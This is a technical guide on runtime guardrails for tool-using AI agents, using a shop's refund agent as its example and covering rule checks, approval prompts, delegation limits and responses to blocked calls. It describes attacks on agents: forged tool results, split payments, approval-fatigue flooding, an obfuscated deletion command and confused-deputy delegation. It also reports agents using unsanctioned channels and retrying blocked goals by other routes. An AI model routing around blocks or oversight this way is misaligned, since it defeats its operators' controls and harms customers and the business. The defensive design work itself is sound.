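The first line makes this an allowlist. If a developer later adds a `change_address` tool, the agent can't use it until someone writes an entry for it. With a blocklist, the agent could use the new tool as soon as it was added.

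The argument rules need facts from outside the conversation. The amount paid must come from the order database, because the model may repeat a wrong price that a customer mentioned. The rule also counts earlier refunds on the same order, so that the agent can't refund the same 40 euros twice. The customer's identity must come from the login, because someone could pose as another customer in a message. *aiAuthZ* ties every incoming message to its human sender, which blocked identity-spoofing cases that a policy on actions alone missed. The shop needs no rule about who receives the money, because `issue_refund` has no recipient argument and always refunds the original card.

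To check the precondition, the runtime must use its own record of tool calls, because a customer can type a fake tool result into the chat. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed attacks from a public contest in which people tried to get a banking agent to send money to a forbidden recipient. Some contestants had pasted in a forged approval of the recipient from the agent's verification tool. When models received these whole conversations and nothing checked their transfers, 111 of 1,441 runs paid a forbidden recipient, and 7 of the 14 models did so at least once. When code compared each recipient with an allowlist, none of 1,234 runs paid one.

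The rate limit caps the number of refunds and the cumulative limit caps their sum. If *a* is the proposed refund and *r<sub>i</sub>* are the customer's refunds in the past 24 hours, the runtime allows the call only if

$$a + \sum_i r_i \le 200$$

A rolling window of 24 hours is safer than a calendar day, which would let a customer collect 200 euros just before midnight and another 200 just after. The runtime should also reserve the amount when it checks the total. Otherwise, if the customer has already received 90 euros and two more requests for 90 arrive together, each check computes a total of 180 and both requests pass. If a payment fails, the runtime releases the reservation.

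A customer with ten accounts could still collect 2,000 euros a day, so the shop also needs a daily limit on refunds to all customers combined. The runtime should pass requests beyond that limit to a human reviewer. If it refused them, an attacker who used up the limit would also block honest customers' refunds for the rest of the day.

### Three refunds under the policy

The table shows the policy applied to three refunds: 40 euros for the broken order, 900 euros as requested in a delivery note, and 90 euros to a customer who has already received two 90-euro refunds that day. In each case the agent has looked up the order, and the runtime stops at the first refusal.

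| Layer | 40 euros on a 40-euro order | 900 euros on a 40-euro order | Third refund of 90 euros, on a 95-euro order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Precondition | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Amount paid | Pass | Refuse | Pass |
| Number of refunds | Pass (1 of 5) | | Pass (3 of 5) |
| Daily total | Pass (40 of 200) | | Refuse (270 of 200) |
| Approval above 100 euros | Not needed | | |

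If an agent tries to issue three 90-euro refunds in one day, each just below the amount that needs approval, only a limit on the daily total stops the third one. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attack that split a payment into small pieces succeeded in every test without a cumulative limit and in none with one.

The checks on price and totals come before approval so that a person never sees a request for 900 euros on a 40-euro order, which they might approve by mistake. But when a request fails the daily total check, the shop might prefer to ask a person instead of refusing, since a customer may really have received three broken orders.

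### Rules as trigger, condition and enforcement

Developers can write such policies in ordinary code, but a rule language makes them easier to read and change. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language in which every rule has a trigger, a condition to check and an action to enforce. Their example is a bank transfer that needs the user's confirmation unless the recipient is a family member. For the shop, two rules could look like this:

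```
rule @refund_above_price
trigger issue_refund
check exceeds_amount_paid
enforce stop
end

rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check is_above_100_euros
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is an event. It can be a planned action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task. When it occurs, the software evaluates the conditions, which are functions that return true or false. Each function can use the user's request and the history of the run. Formally, a rule consists of an event *η*, a set of conditions *P* and a list of enforcement steps *E*. It fires if *η* occurs and every condition in *P* is true for the request *u* and the history *τ*:

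$$\forall p \in P:\; p(u, \tau) = \text{true}$$

A rule fires only when all of its conditions are true, so a developer who wants it to fire on either of two conditions has to write two rules or combine the conditions inside one function. A condition such as `exceeds_amount_paid` is ordinary Python, so it can query the order database, but a mistake in that function can make the rule fire when it shouldn't or fail to fire when it should.

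AgentSpec can enforce a rule in four ways. `stop` ends the task, `user_inspection` asks the user whether to proceed, and `invoke_action` runs a fixed action instead. `llm_self_examine` shows the model which rule it broke and prompts it for a different action. This last option suits a case where a tool call specifies 45 euros for a 40-euro order, because `stop` would end the conversation. But self-examination is safe only if the runtime checks the new action too.

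An AgentSpec rule acts only when its trigger and conditions match, so the agent can use any tool that no rule mentions. The Open Agent Passport instead blocks any call that it does not authorize. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the passport as a signed file that lists what an agent may do and its limits, such as $5,000 per payment. Before each call, the software checks that the passport is active, that it includes the requested capability and that a policy exists for that capability. It refuses the call if any check fails or if the authorization service is down.

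The passport includes a ready-made refund policy that requires an amount, a currency and a reason. The policy rejects the refund if the amount is above a fixed maximum or if the currency or reason is not on a list. It doesn't compare the amount with the price of the order. Its rules can only compare values and look them up in lists, so the shop's runtime would have to fetch the price from a database and supply it with the call. Limiting the rules this way guarantees that every evaluation finishes, whereas arbitrary Python might run forever.

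The March 2026 version also judged each call separately. Uchibeke acknowledges that several small transfers could therefore each stay under a limit but together exceed it, and says that a draft of the next version keeps running totals. The specification includes a verdict that sends a call to a person, but the software did not yet implement it.

### Rules compared with model judges

Yang compared rules with a model judge in AgentTrust, which has 170 rules about shell commands, file access and similar actions. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a simpler rule-based check for agents on a developer's own computer. The check allows an action, denies it or asks the user.

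The results below all come from the systems' own developers. Yang's test used DeepSeek-V3, a general model, as the judge, with a short safety prompt.

| Check | Test | Unwanted actions that got through | Acceptable actions stopped or flagged | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust, rules only | 630 commands | 6.4% | 2.1% | 2 ms |
| Model judge only | Same commands | 1.7% | 3.2% | 1.3 s |
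| AgentTrust, rules and judge | Same commands | 0.3% | 4.8% | 9 ms, or about 1.6 s when the judge is needed |
| AgentWall, rules | 14 tests | None | 1 call | 0.2 ms |
| AgentSpec, rules | Robot tasks in ten hazard categories | None | Success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | 1 ms |
| Open Agent Passport, rules | 69,297 replayed attacks | None | Not measured | 53 ms, measured separately |

In Yang's test, the rules missed more dangerous commands than the judge did, but the judge flagged more acceptable ones. The combined version blocked any command that matched a rule and sent the rest to the judge. This removed nearly all the misses but more than doubled the false alarms. If 1% of an agent's commands were dangerous, the combined check would raise about 44 extra false alarms for each additional dangerous command it stopped. That many false alarms are worth accepting when a command could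 delete a customer database, but not when it could only change a colour on a website.

The test favours the rules because Yang wrote both the rules and the commands, labelled the commands, and added rules after seeing which of the 630 commands the system had missed. The judge was not tuned this way. It also used DeepSeek-V3, which dates from December 2024, and a current model would probably do better. When Yang ran the same model inside NeMo Guardrails with a different prompt, it flagged 98.4% of the acceptable commands, compared with 3.2% for the judge. A poor prompt can therefore matter far more than the choice between rules and a judge.

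Rules that match text are also easy to evade. The command `r=rm; $r -rf /` deletes everything, although `rm -rf` never appears in it. AgentTrust rewrites nine kinds of disguised command as plain ones before it applies the rules. Without this step, the miss rate on the 630 commands rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. AgentTrust also has a tracker for attacks that spread over several steps, but switching it off changed no result, because every test consisted of a single command. The tests therefore don't show whether the tracker would detect a series of small refunds.

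AgentWall's rules mostly worked as written in 14 tests, with one failure, but 14 tests are far too few to estimate its error rates. In the failed test, AgentWall refused the command `rm -rf /tmp/test` because a rule against `rm -rf /` matched any command that began with those characters. It should have asked the user instead, since the command deletes a temporary folder. In another test, a limit of 30 calls per minute correctly allowed the first 30 of 35 calls and refused the other five.

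The evidence for the Open Agent Passport is larger and uses real attackers, though Uchibeke founded the company that develops it. The 4,371 attacks came from a contest with a $6,500 prize pool, and Uchibeke replayed them on 14 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In the settings where the agent could pay some recipients but not others, models without the passport's check paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, they did so in none of 69,297 runs. They still paid an approved recipient in 25,370 of those runs, so the check did not simply block every payment.

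A check that compares each recipient with a list should allow no payments to anyone not on it, so the result mainly shows that the check worked as intended and that no transfer bypassed it. The benefit over the models alone was also small, at 140 payments (0.18% of runs), and nearly half of those came from attacks in a single contest session. Every request came from an attacker, so the test doesn't measure how often the check would block an honest customer. An earlier result from the contest, no successes in 879 attempts, is even weaker evidence because the policy for those attempts permitted no payments.

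Wang and colleagues also tested AgentSpec on 750 risky instructions to a coding agent. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. In two of the 25 categories, the rules flagged nothing because the programs didn't contain the flaw the instructions had asked for. Without those categories, the share is 91%, which matches the paper's claim of more than 90%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run.

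A judge is most useful for open-ended actions such as shell commands, where nobody can list every dangerous variant in advance.

### Pausing for a person

Some actions require judgment that shouldn't be left to rules or a model. A 150-euro refund for a damaged table may be fair, but the shop wants an employee to look at the photos before approving it. The approval cycle has five steps.

1. The runtime pauses. It holds the call to `issue_refund` and does not execute it.
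2. It saves the conversation, the pending call and the results so far. The employee may answer hours later, and the program may restart in the meantime.
3. It shows the employee the exact action, including the order, the amount, the price paid and any earlier refunds. These details should come from the call and the database. The model's own summary might say 50 euros when the call says 150.
4. The employee approves or rejects the call. The runtime records who decided and when.
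5. The runtime resumes. It runs its other checks again, because a colleague may have refunded the order while the call was waiting, and then executes the saved call. If the employee rejected it, the model receives the rejection as the tool's result.

An approval should cover one call with one set of arguments, and it should expire. If a later call changes the amount from 150 euros to 160, it needs a new approval. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a harmless call and then change the arguments.

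Many products skip most of the third step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agents' approval systems, found that most prompts show only a raw command on a single line. Some ask whether to allow an action without giving any context.

Even a clear rejection may not show whether the user objects to the method or the goal. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, an agent may respond to a denial by finding another way to do the same thing, which is helpful only if the user objected just to the method. A rejection should therefore include a reason, and the runtime's fixed limits should also cover alternative methods.

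### Do people read what they approve?

Most of the evidence on this comes from coding agents, because they ask for approval so often. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, which a careful user would also approve, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts.

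According to a blog post by Hyrax, Anthropic compared human testers with its classifier on 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers stopped 143 (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who see many similar prompts stop paying attention. But the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the main cause of the misses. They may not have understood the commands, or may have cared less than they would have if their own files were at risk. Anthropic was also comparing manual review with its own product. The figures for dangerous commands don't include how often the classifier blocked safe ones.

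The number and content of approval prompts both appear to matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files.

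An attacker can exploit fatigue by making the agent send repeated approval requests until the person gives in. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, this attack always succeeded against the modelled approver when the number of requests was unlimited. With limits, it succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials for most designs. The runtime should therefore cap approval requests too, and should not resubmit a call for approval right after someone rejects it.

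Approval is therefore a weak replacement for a fixed limit in the shop. An employee who reviews every refund will probably approve the third 90-euro refund as quickly as the first, while the limit on the daily total blocks it even when the employee is tired.

### Reducing the number of prompts

The simplest way to reduce approval prompts is to let users approve a kind of action once and for all. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that two other coding agents, Copilot CLI and Codex, distinguish a single approval from one that lasts for a session or longer. The survey of approval systems warns that "always allow" reduces fatigue but silently widens what the agent may do. After the user approves one harmless command, the permission also covers commands they have never seen.

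A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. An agent can act inside it without asking for permission, because these restrictions limit the damage it can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but hard to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability. Users can also switch off all permission prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

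Auto mode uses a classifier to decide which actions can run without a permission prompt. If the classifier keeps blocking the agent's actions, the user eventually gets a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic warns that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it lacks context about the user's systems, and that it may also block harmless actions. Anthropic still recommended running the agent in an isolated environment. The May 2026 survey reported that no production system used this kind of risk-based screening. By August, auto mode was the default on most of Anthropic's subscription plans.

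Users can supervise an agent just as much with fewer approval prompts. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), usage data show that experienced users of Claude Code switched on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. This is reasonable when a developer can restore the code from a backup, but it is too late for an employee to step in after the agent has issued a refund.

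Removing the wrong prompts can also let attacks through unseen. *Approve What, Exactly?* modelled sessions of ten tasks in which each prompt made the person more likely to approve the next. When prompts covered only amounts and new recipients, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions. Actions that no longer needed a prompt accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. This fatigue effect is an assumption, and different assumptions change which policy does best. The shop should first set fixed limits on what the agent can do without approval, then choose the threshold.

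### What restrictions cost

Restrictions also stop useful work. In the robot test, AgentSpec lowered success on safe tasks by 4.4 percentage points, so the agent failed about one in 13 of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed. Wang and colleagues call this "perhaps acceptable", since the rules prevented every hazardous task in the test. The same failure rate may not be acceptable in the shop, where one in 13 honest customers would have to wait for an employee.

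How much the rules interfere with useful actions depends mainly on how precise they are. Wang and colleagues wrote a rule that lets a robot pour water only onto objects on a list of suitable ones, such as houseplants. When they asked OpenAI's o1 to write rules from short safety guidelines, it turned a vague warning about pouring liquids into a ban on all pouring, which also stopped the robot from watering the plants.

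The tests of AgentTrust, AgentWall and the Open Agent Passport did not measure whether agents still finished ordinary tasks. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, which suggests that waiting for approval slows work. But these customers chose to use auto mode, so they may have been more productive anyway, and a larger number of changes doesn't always mean better code.

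The shop can measure how often the new policy refuses correct refunds by testing it on a few hundred refunds that employees approved in the past. Suppose customers often get their 5 euros of postage back, but the database field for the amount paid leaves out postage. The rule would then refuse a correct refund of 45 euros for a 40-euro item. The developer should fix the field rather than raise every limit by 5 euros.

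### Permissions broader than they look

A rule can permit far more than its author intended, even when it works exactly as written. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that approving `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation, authorizes whatever code the file contains. If the agent can edit that file, it can change what the approved command does. Approving all use of a command shell permits almost everything the computer can do. Once a permitted command starts another program, the runtime may no longer detect what that program does.

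Permission for a whole website has the same problem. The example passport in *Before the Tool Call* allows requests to `api.github.com`, the address through which programs use the code-hosting site GitHub. The rule's author may only want the agent to read documentation, but an agent with a suitable key can use the same address to publish the shop's private code. Even a rule for a single type of request may be too broad. In Yang's example, a command that uploads data to a web address may be harmless or disastrous depending on which file it sends.

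The best solution is usually a narrower tool. With a general database tool, the shop would have to check every possible query, while `look_up_order` can return only one order. If the agent needs web access, the rule should specify the request type and the exact path, and the agent's key should be read-only.

Some agents need a shell. A sandbox limits the files and addresses that shell commands, and any programs they start, can reach. But it doesn't check the purpose of a permitted request. In an example from *Before the Tool Call*, an agent with a limit of $100 per payment sends $500 through a connection that the sandbox allows, and the payment succeeds. The payment tool still needs its own limit, and the key to the payment system should stay outside the sandbox.

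## Limits on which other agents an agent may use

`issue_refund` can't pay out more than the customer paid, but the support agent might be able to get around that limit by asking the shop's billing agent to send money another way, such as by crediting an invoice. The runtime therefore also has to limit which agents an agent may contact, what it passes to them and what they may do for it.

### Handoffs, delegation and group conversations

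In a handoff, control of the task moves to another agent. For example, a support agent might transfer a customer with a disputed invoice to a billing agent, which then writes the next reply. In delegation, the support agent keeps control of the conversation. It asks the billing agent whether the invoice is paid and receives the answer much as it would a tool's result. In a group conversation, several agents write to a shared discussion, and a fixed order or a model determines which agent writes next.

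| Form | Who answers the customer | What the runtime can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | The new agent | The possible recipients, when a transfer may happen, how much of the conversation goes along |
| Delegation | The agent that asked | The possible helpers, their tools and budget, the format of the result |
| Group conversation | One member, or a final step that combines the views | The members, who may write after whom, who sees which messages, the number of rounds |

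OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends handoffs when a specialist should take over the next reply, and delegation for bounded tasks such as summarizing a text. It also advises starting with one agent, because splitting the work too early adds prompts and approval points without necessarily improving anything.

Delegation is usually the easiest of the three to contain, because the runtime can check the helper's result before the first agent gets it. A handoff exposes more because, according to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the new agent sees the entire previous conversation by default. In the shop, that would include the delivery note with the request for 900 euros. The developer can supply an input filter, a function that edits the history before the transfer. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls, so the billing agent has to look up the order again, and it will read the same note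 unless its lookup tool leaves notes out.

### Permitted transfers as a graph

In a directed graph of agents, each point is an agent, and an arrow from one agent to another means that the first may transfer or delegate a task to the second. The runtime blocks any transfer without an arrow.

The simplest graph for the shop has two points and one arrow, from the support agent to the billing agent. The billing agent has to finish the task or pass it to an employee. Adding an arrow back creates a cycle, so a task can bounce between the two agents. Suppose a customer wants the postage refunded on an order that arrived broken. The support agent's instructions assign postage charges to billing, so it hands the customer over. The billing agent's instructions assign broken orders to support, so it hands the customer back. Since nothing has changed, the same thing will probably happen again. The graph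 permits every transfer, and turn caps won't stop the loop either if each agent's count restarts when it receives the task.

Removing the arrow back fixes the problem. In a graph without cycles, a task can never return to an agent it has left, so with *n* agents there can be at most *n* − 1 transfers in a row. But then the billing agent can't send back a customer whom the support agent transferred by mistake. The shop could instead keep both arrows and limit the number of transfers. In OpenAI's toolkit, each handoff has an `is_enabled` setting, which can be a function that returns "false" after two transfers, leaving an employee as the only option.

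A graph also shows indirect access. If the support agent may delegate to the billing agent, and the billing agent may delegate to a payments agent, the support agent can reach the payments agent even though no arrow connects them directly. For every agent that reads text from strangers, the developer should follow the arrows to the end and list everything the agent can reach.

The graph covers only transfers that pass through the runtime, so two agents that can write to the same folder can still leave messages for each other there. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI test agents had exchanged messages through an unsanctioned channel in July. A list of permitted partners therefore needs to be combined with isolation that actually blocks other channels.

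### How frameworks express these limits

The entries for CrewAI, AutoGen and Claude Code describe versions from 2025 or earlier, and the details may have changed.

| Framework | How a developer sets the limit |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's toolkit | A list of handoffs for each agent, with a switch or function for each handoff |
| Docker's agent configuration | A list of handoffs for each agent |
| PraisonAI | A list of agents that may, or may not, receive handoffs |
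| LangGraph | Arrows between steps, which the developer draws in advance |
| CrewAI | A switch that lets an agent delegate |
| AutoGen | A table of which agent may speak after which in a group conversation |
| Claude Code | A list of tools for each subagent |

OpenAI's toolkit gives the model a separate tool for each agent it may hand off to, with a name such as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. The model has no tool for handing off to any other agent. Docker further restricts handoffs to agents declared in the same configuration file, so that a handoff never opens a network connection. It has a separate tool, `transfer_task`, for delegating a task and getting the result back.

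PraisonAI's *HandoffFilters* lists four options: allow all handoffs, deny all, allow only named agents, or deny named agents. Denying named agents has the usual weakness of a blocklist, since it allows any agent that isn't on the list. An on/off switch for delegation is coarser because it controls whether an agent may delegate but not to whom.

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) explain in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* that coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor limit agents to delegating a task and returning a result. The agents therefore form a tree with the main agent at the root, and no helper can pass a task sideways to another.

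Fixed paths between agents also tend to use fewer model calls and tokens than delegation that agents choose as they work. Orogat and colleagues planned the same trip with the same model in two frameworks. LangGraph, with a fixed path, made 4 model calls and used 138 input tokens. CrewAI, where a planner delegated to specialists, made 7 calls and used 2,677 input tokens. Part of the difference comes from CrewAI calling the model again after each tool result, and one small task isn't enough to estimate how much a typical shop would save. A fixed path can't adapt when a customer asks for something the developer didn't foresee.

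### Depth, fan-out and a shared budget

When agents can start other agents, their number grows very quickly. Suppose each agent may start *b* others (the fan-out), and this may continue for *d* levels (the depth). One request can then create

$$b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b\,(b^d - 1)}{b - 1}$$

further agents, for any *b* above 1. The table uses a fan-out of four and gives every agent, including the first, a cap of 20 turns.

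| Depth | Further agents | Permitted turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 420 |
| 3 | 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 | 1,700 |
| 4 | 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 | 6,820 |

At depth three, one customer's message can lead to 1,700 turns without any agent exceeding its cap. Reducing the depth to two cuts this to 420 turns. Keeping the depth at three but halving the fan-out to two cuts it to 300 turns, shared among the first agent and 14 others.

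*Overlaying Governance* (2026) classifies kinds of delegation, including one in which the chain of delegations has a fixed maximum length. The runtime has to track depth itself, giving each new agent its parent's depth plus one. The fan-out limit must count every agent the parent ever starts. If it only limited the parent to four agents running at once, the parent could start a new one whenever another finished, with no limit on the total.

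Even with these limits, the whole tree needs a shared budget. Passing the remaining budget to each new agent works when agents run one after another, but not when they run in parallel. If 100 turns are left and the runtime gives all 100 to each of four helpers, they can take 400. The runtime could instead give each helper 25 turns and reclaim the unused ones, or keep a single counter for the customer's request and reduce it before every model call by any agent. A single counter wastes fewer turns, but one busy helper could use them all, so each agent still needs its own cap. The runtime should also reserve a few turns for the first agent so it can tell the customer what the helpers found.

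Stopping the first agent doesn't necessarily stop the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "orphaned instances" for helpers that keep running after their supervisor has ended. If the support agent times out, the runtime must also stop everything below it in the tree.

### A helper should not have more rights than its caller

An agent called by another agent should have only permissions that its caller has for the task. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a 2026 paper, writes this rule as *K<sub>2</sub>* ⊆ *K<sub>1</sub>*, meaning that the second agent's permissions are a subset of the first's. In the paper's example, one agent delegates the analysis of a document to another, which then tries to write to the user's mailbox. The attempt fails even if an attacker fully controls the second agent, because the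 delegation didn't include permission to write to the mailbox.

In the shop, the billing agent has permissions of its own, so the runtime needs the overlap of three sets:

$$K_{\text{effective}} = K_{\text{support}} \cap K_{\text{billing}} \cap K_{\text{task}}$$

Suppose the billing agent may pay up to 2,000 euros in its own work, while the support agent may refund up to 100 euros without approval. If the support agent asks the billing agent whether an invoice has been paid, the task needs only permission to read that invoice, so the billing agent can't pay anyone during it. If the task is a 40-euro refund, the billing agent can pay at most 40 euros.

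Without this rule, an agent can get around its limits by asking an agent with more authority to act for it. Security researchers call the second agent a "confused deputy", because it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes one such failure. A user lets a coordinating agent summarize invoices from an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the coordinator passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out the read-only restriction. The finance agent has a valid key, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify which agent called it, but it can't determine that a stranger's email started the request.

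Telling the finance agent to refuse suspicious requests would help only when it recognised them. It is safer for the runtime to attach the original limits to the request and for the payment tool to check them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a less obvious way around the rule, in which an agent without a permission configures and starts a new agent that has it. The runtime must therefore apply the subset rule to new agents too, and prevent the caller from choosing their keys freely.

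The shop created the billing agent to do things the support agent can't, but the support agent can have a right to something without having the tool for it. For example, the shop can give the support agent the right to know whether its customer has paid an invoice, while giving only the billing agent access to the invoice database. For a payment above the support agent's limit, an employee should decide, or the billing agent should start from the shop's own records and treat the support agent's message like a claim from a customer.

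Popular frameworks mostly leave such limits to the developer. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ran a scripted agent in LangGraph that requested tools outside its task, and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three frameworks prevented such calls by default, though none is presented as an authorization system. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, did better because its specification ties each access token (a digital pass) to one server. However, it doesn't require a token with narrower permissions when one agent delegates to another.

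Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that issues a new short-lived token at each delegation. The token covers only the subtask and works only for the agent that receives it. Every tool call passes through the broker, which checks the token without consulting a model. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised helper agent could reach all 8,100 actions in the environment with the usual shared key, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

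The size of that gap means little, because Dantuluri and Sundi chose the 8,100 actions, and 1.5 is the average number of actions they had delegated. The test does show that what the helper could do depended on its task, not on the size of the environment. Both researchers work for a company that sells this kind of protection. The broker can't stop misuse within the delegated rights. A hijacked helper with permission for one 40-euro refund could still issue it to a customer who isn't owed one.

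Permissions may also change while a task is running. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes a helper's maximum permissions from those it has at a given moment. If the shop freezes refunds because of suspected fraud, a helper that started ten minutes earlier should also lose the right to issue them. The payment tool therefore has to check permissions at every call, not just when the helper starts.

### Checks that stop at a transfer

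A transfer can also bypass a guardrail that works perfectly well for one agent. Suppose both of the shop's agents have checks on their input and output in OpenAI's toolkit, and the support agent hands a customer to the billing agent, which writes the final answer. By OpenAI's rules, these checks run:

| Check | Does it run? |
|---|---|
| Support agent's input check | Yes |
| Support agent's output check | No |
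| Billing agent's input check | No |
| Billing agent's output check | Yes |
| Check attached to `issue_refund` | Yes, whichever agent calls it |

Developers can easily miss in testing that an agent's input check runs only if that agent is the first in the run. Suppose the billing agent's input check confirms that the customer has logged in. The check runs when the developer tests the billing agent alone, but not when another agent hands off to it. The login check therefore belongs on the billing tools, and the function that enables the handoff can repeat it. By contrast, a tool that needs a person's approval pauses the whole run, even after a handoff or inside a delegated task.

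Messages between agents need their own checks. OWASP's list of risks for agentic applications, summarized in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, has two relevant categories. "Insecure inter-agent communication" covers forged, intercepted or altered messages. The runtime should label each message with its real sender, because anyone can type "this is the support agent, and the refund is approved" into a chat. "Cascading failures" are single faults that spread through agents, tools and workflows. For example, a wrong price from the order database could lead to a wrong refund, then a wrong invoice and a wrong email. Verifying senders wouldn't catch this error because every message would be genuine, but an independent check, such as comparing the refund with the card payment, might. A third category, "identity and privilege abuse", includes the confused deputy problem.

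### Do agents work better when they can talk freely?

Limits on communication protect the shop, but they could make the agents worse at their work. Teams of agents already fail often. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators, and found that the gains over single agents were often minimal. The faults included poor system design, agents working at cross purposes and weak checking of results. The study used models that are now old.

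*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful experiment on the effect of communication itself. It compared a single agent with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and layout, and gave each the same total number of steps. In one layout, the agents had no contact, and software simply joined their outputs. In another, they communicated only through a coordinator. In a third, every agent could talk to every other. The table shows average success rates on four of the six sets of tasks, rounded to whole percentages.

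| Task | Single agent | Team without contact | Through a coordinator | Everyone to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Free communication beat the coordinator by about 3 to 5 percentage points on three of these four sets and lost by 2 on financial analysis. With 50 to 100 tasks per combination, differences this small are weak evidence that either is better. The choice between a team and a single agent mattered much more. Agents can work on parts of financial research in parallel, but the planning tasks mostly have to be done in sequence, and the teams used up their steps on coordination. To craft a wall in the game, for example, one agent researched a recipe that took a single lookup, and another checked an inventory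 that everyone could already see.

On the two remaining sets, every layout did slightly worse than a single agent at repairing software, and the results for command-line tasks were mixed. Each of those combinations had only 20 tasks.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents didn't communicate and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of extra work based on the records of each run, so they are easy to misread. The share of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The paper's rule that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time is a useful first guess, though the office tasks don't quite fit it.

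Other results don't settle whether more links between agents are better. Orogat and colleagues found that, with the same model, success at coordinating large groups ranged from above 90% to below 30% depending on which agents could communicate with each other. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (2026) cites earlier work in which a few irregular links did better than connecting every agent to every other. The best arrangement of links probably depends on whether the agents need to agree or just pass on results.

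Adding agents to a group discussion seems to help little. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 debates in which agents discussed a question over several rounds and ended with a wrong answer. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The agents made fewer reasoning errors, but the group more often suppressed a correct answer that only a minority had given. Letting agents retrieve documents helped far more, cutting failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining several facts.

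Many errors appeared in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. Agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates but only 20% of successful ones, while reasoning errors were equally common in both (35%). Agents also failed to correct earlier mistakes much more often in failed debates, but this is partly true by definition, since agents that correct their mistakes usually reach the right answer. Still, the results suggest that the runtime should collect each agent's answer and evidence before showing that agent the others'.

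Restrictions on what agents may send can remove information they need. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives the example of two agents that must decide whether a delivered connector is the right type. One knows which of two types the customer needs, and the other knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely and the agents may exchange only probabilities, each correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whatever it knows. They can't work out the answer from these messages, even though their combined knowledge is enough to determine it. A schema for messages between agents should therefore have fields for facts, such as "type needed" and "type delivered", as well as for a conclusion.

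Most refunds in the shop require a short sequence of steps, like the game's planning tasks, so a single agent should handle them. The billing agent is worth consulting when it has records that the support agent lacks. Its reply can be a few named facts, such as the invoice amount and whether the customer has paid.

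## What happens after a guardrail blocks something

When the runtime blocks a tool call, the model usually generates another step. It may correct the call, repeat it or try another way to reach the same goal. In an incident that Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the coding agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A check stopped the second attempt too. The model's next step depends partly on the information the runtime returns about the blocked call.

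### Six responses to one refused refund

Suppose a customer's 40-euro order arrived broken, and the customer wants a refund for it plus 5 euros for postage. The agent calls `issue_refund` for 45 euros, but it is allowed to refund only the price of the item, so the runtime blocks the call. The runtime can then respond in six ways.

| Response | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Silent refusal | An empty result, or just "not executed" |
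| Error with the violated rule | "Refused: 45 euros is more than the item price of 40 euros" |
| Automatic repair | "Refunded 40 euros instead of 45" |
| Safe substitute | "Sent the customer a postage claim form instead" |
| Escalation | "Waiting for an employee's decision" |
| End of the run | Nothing |

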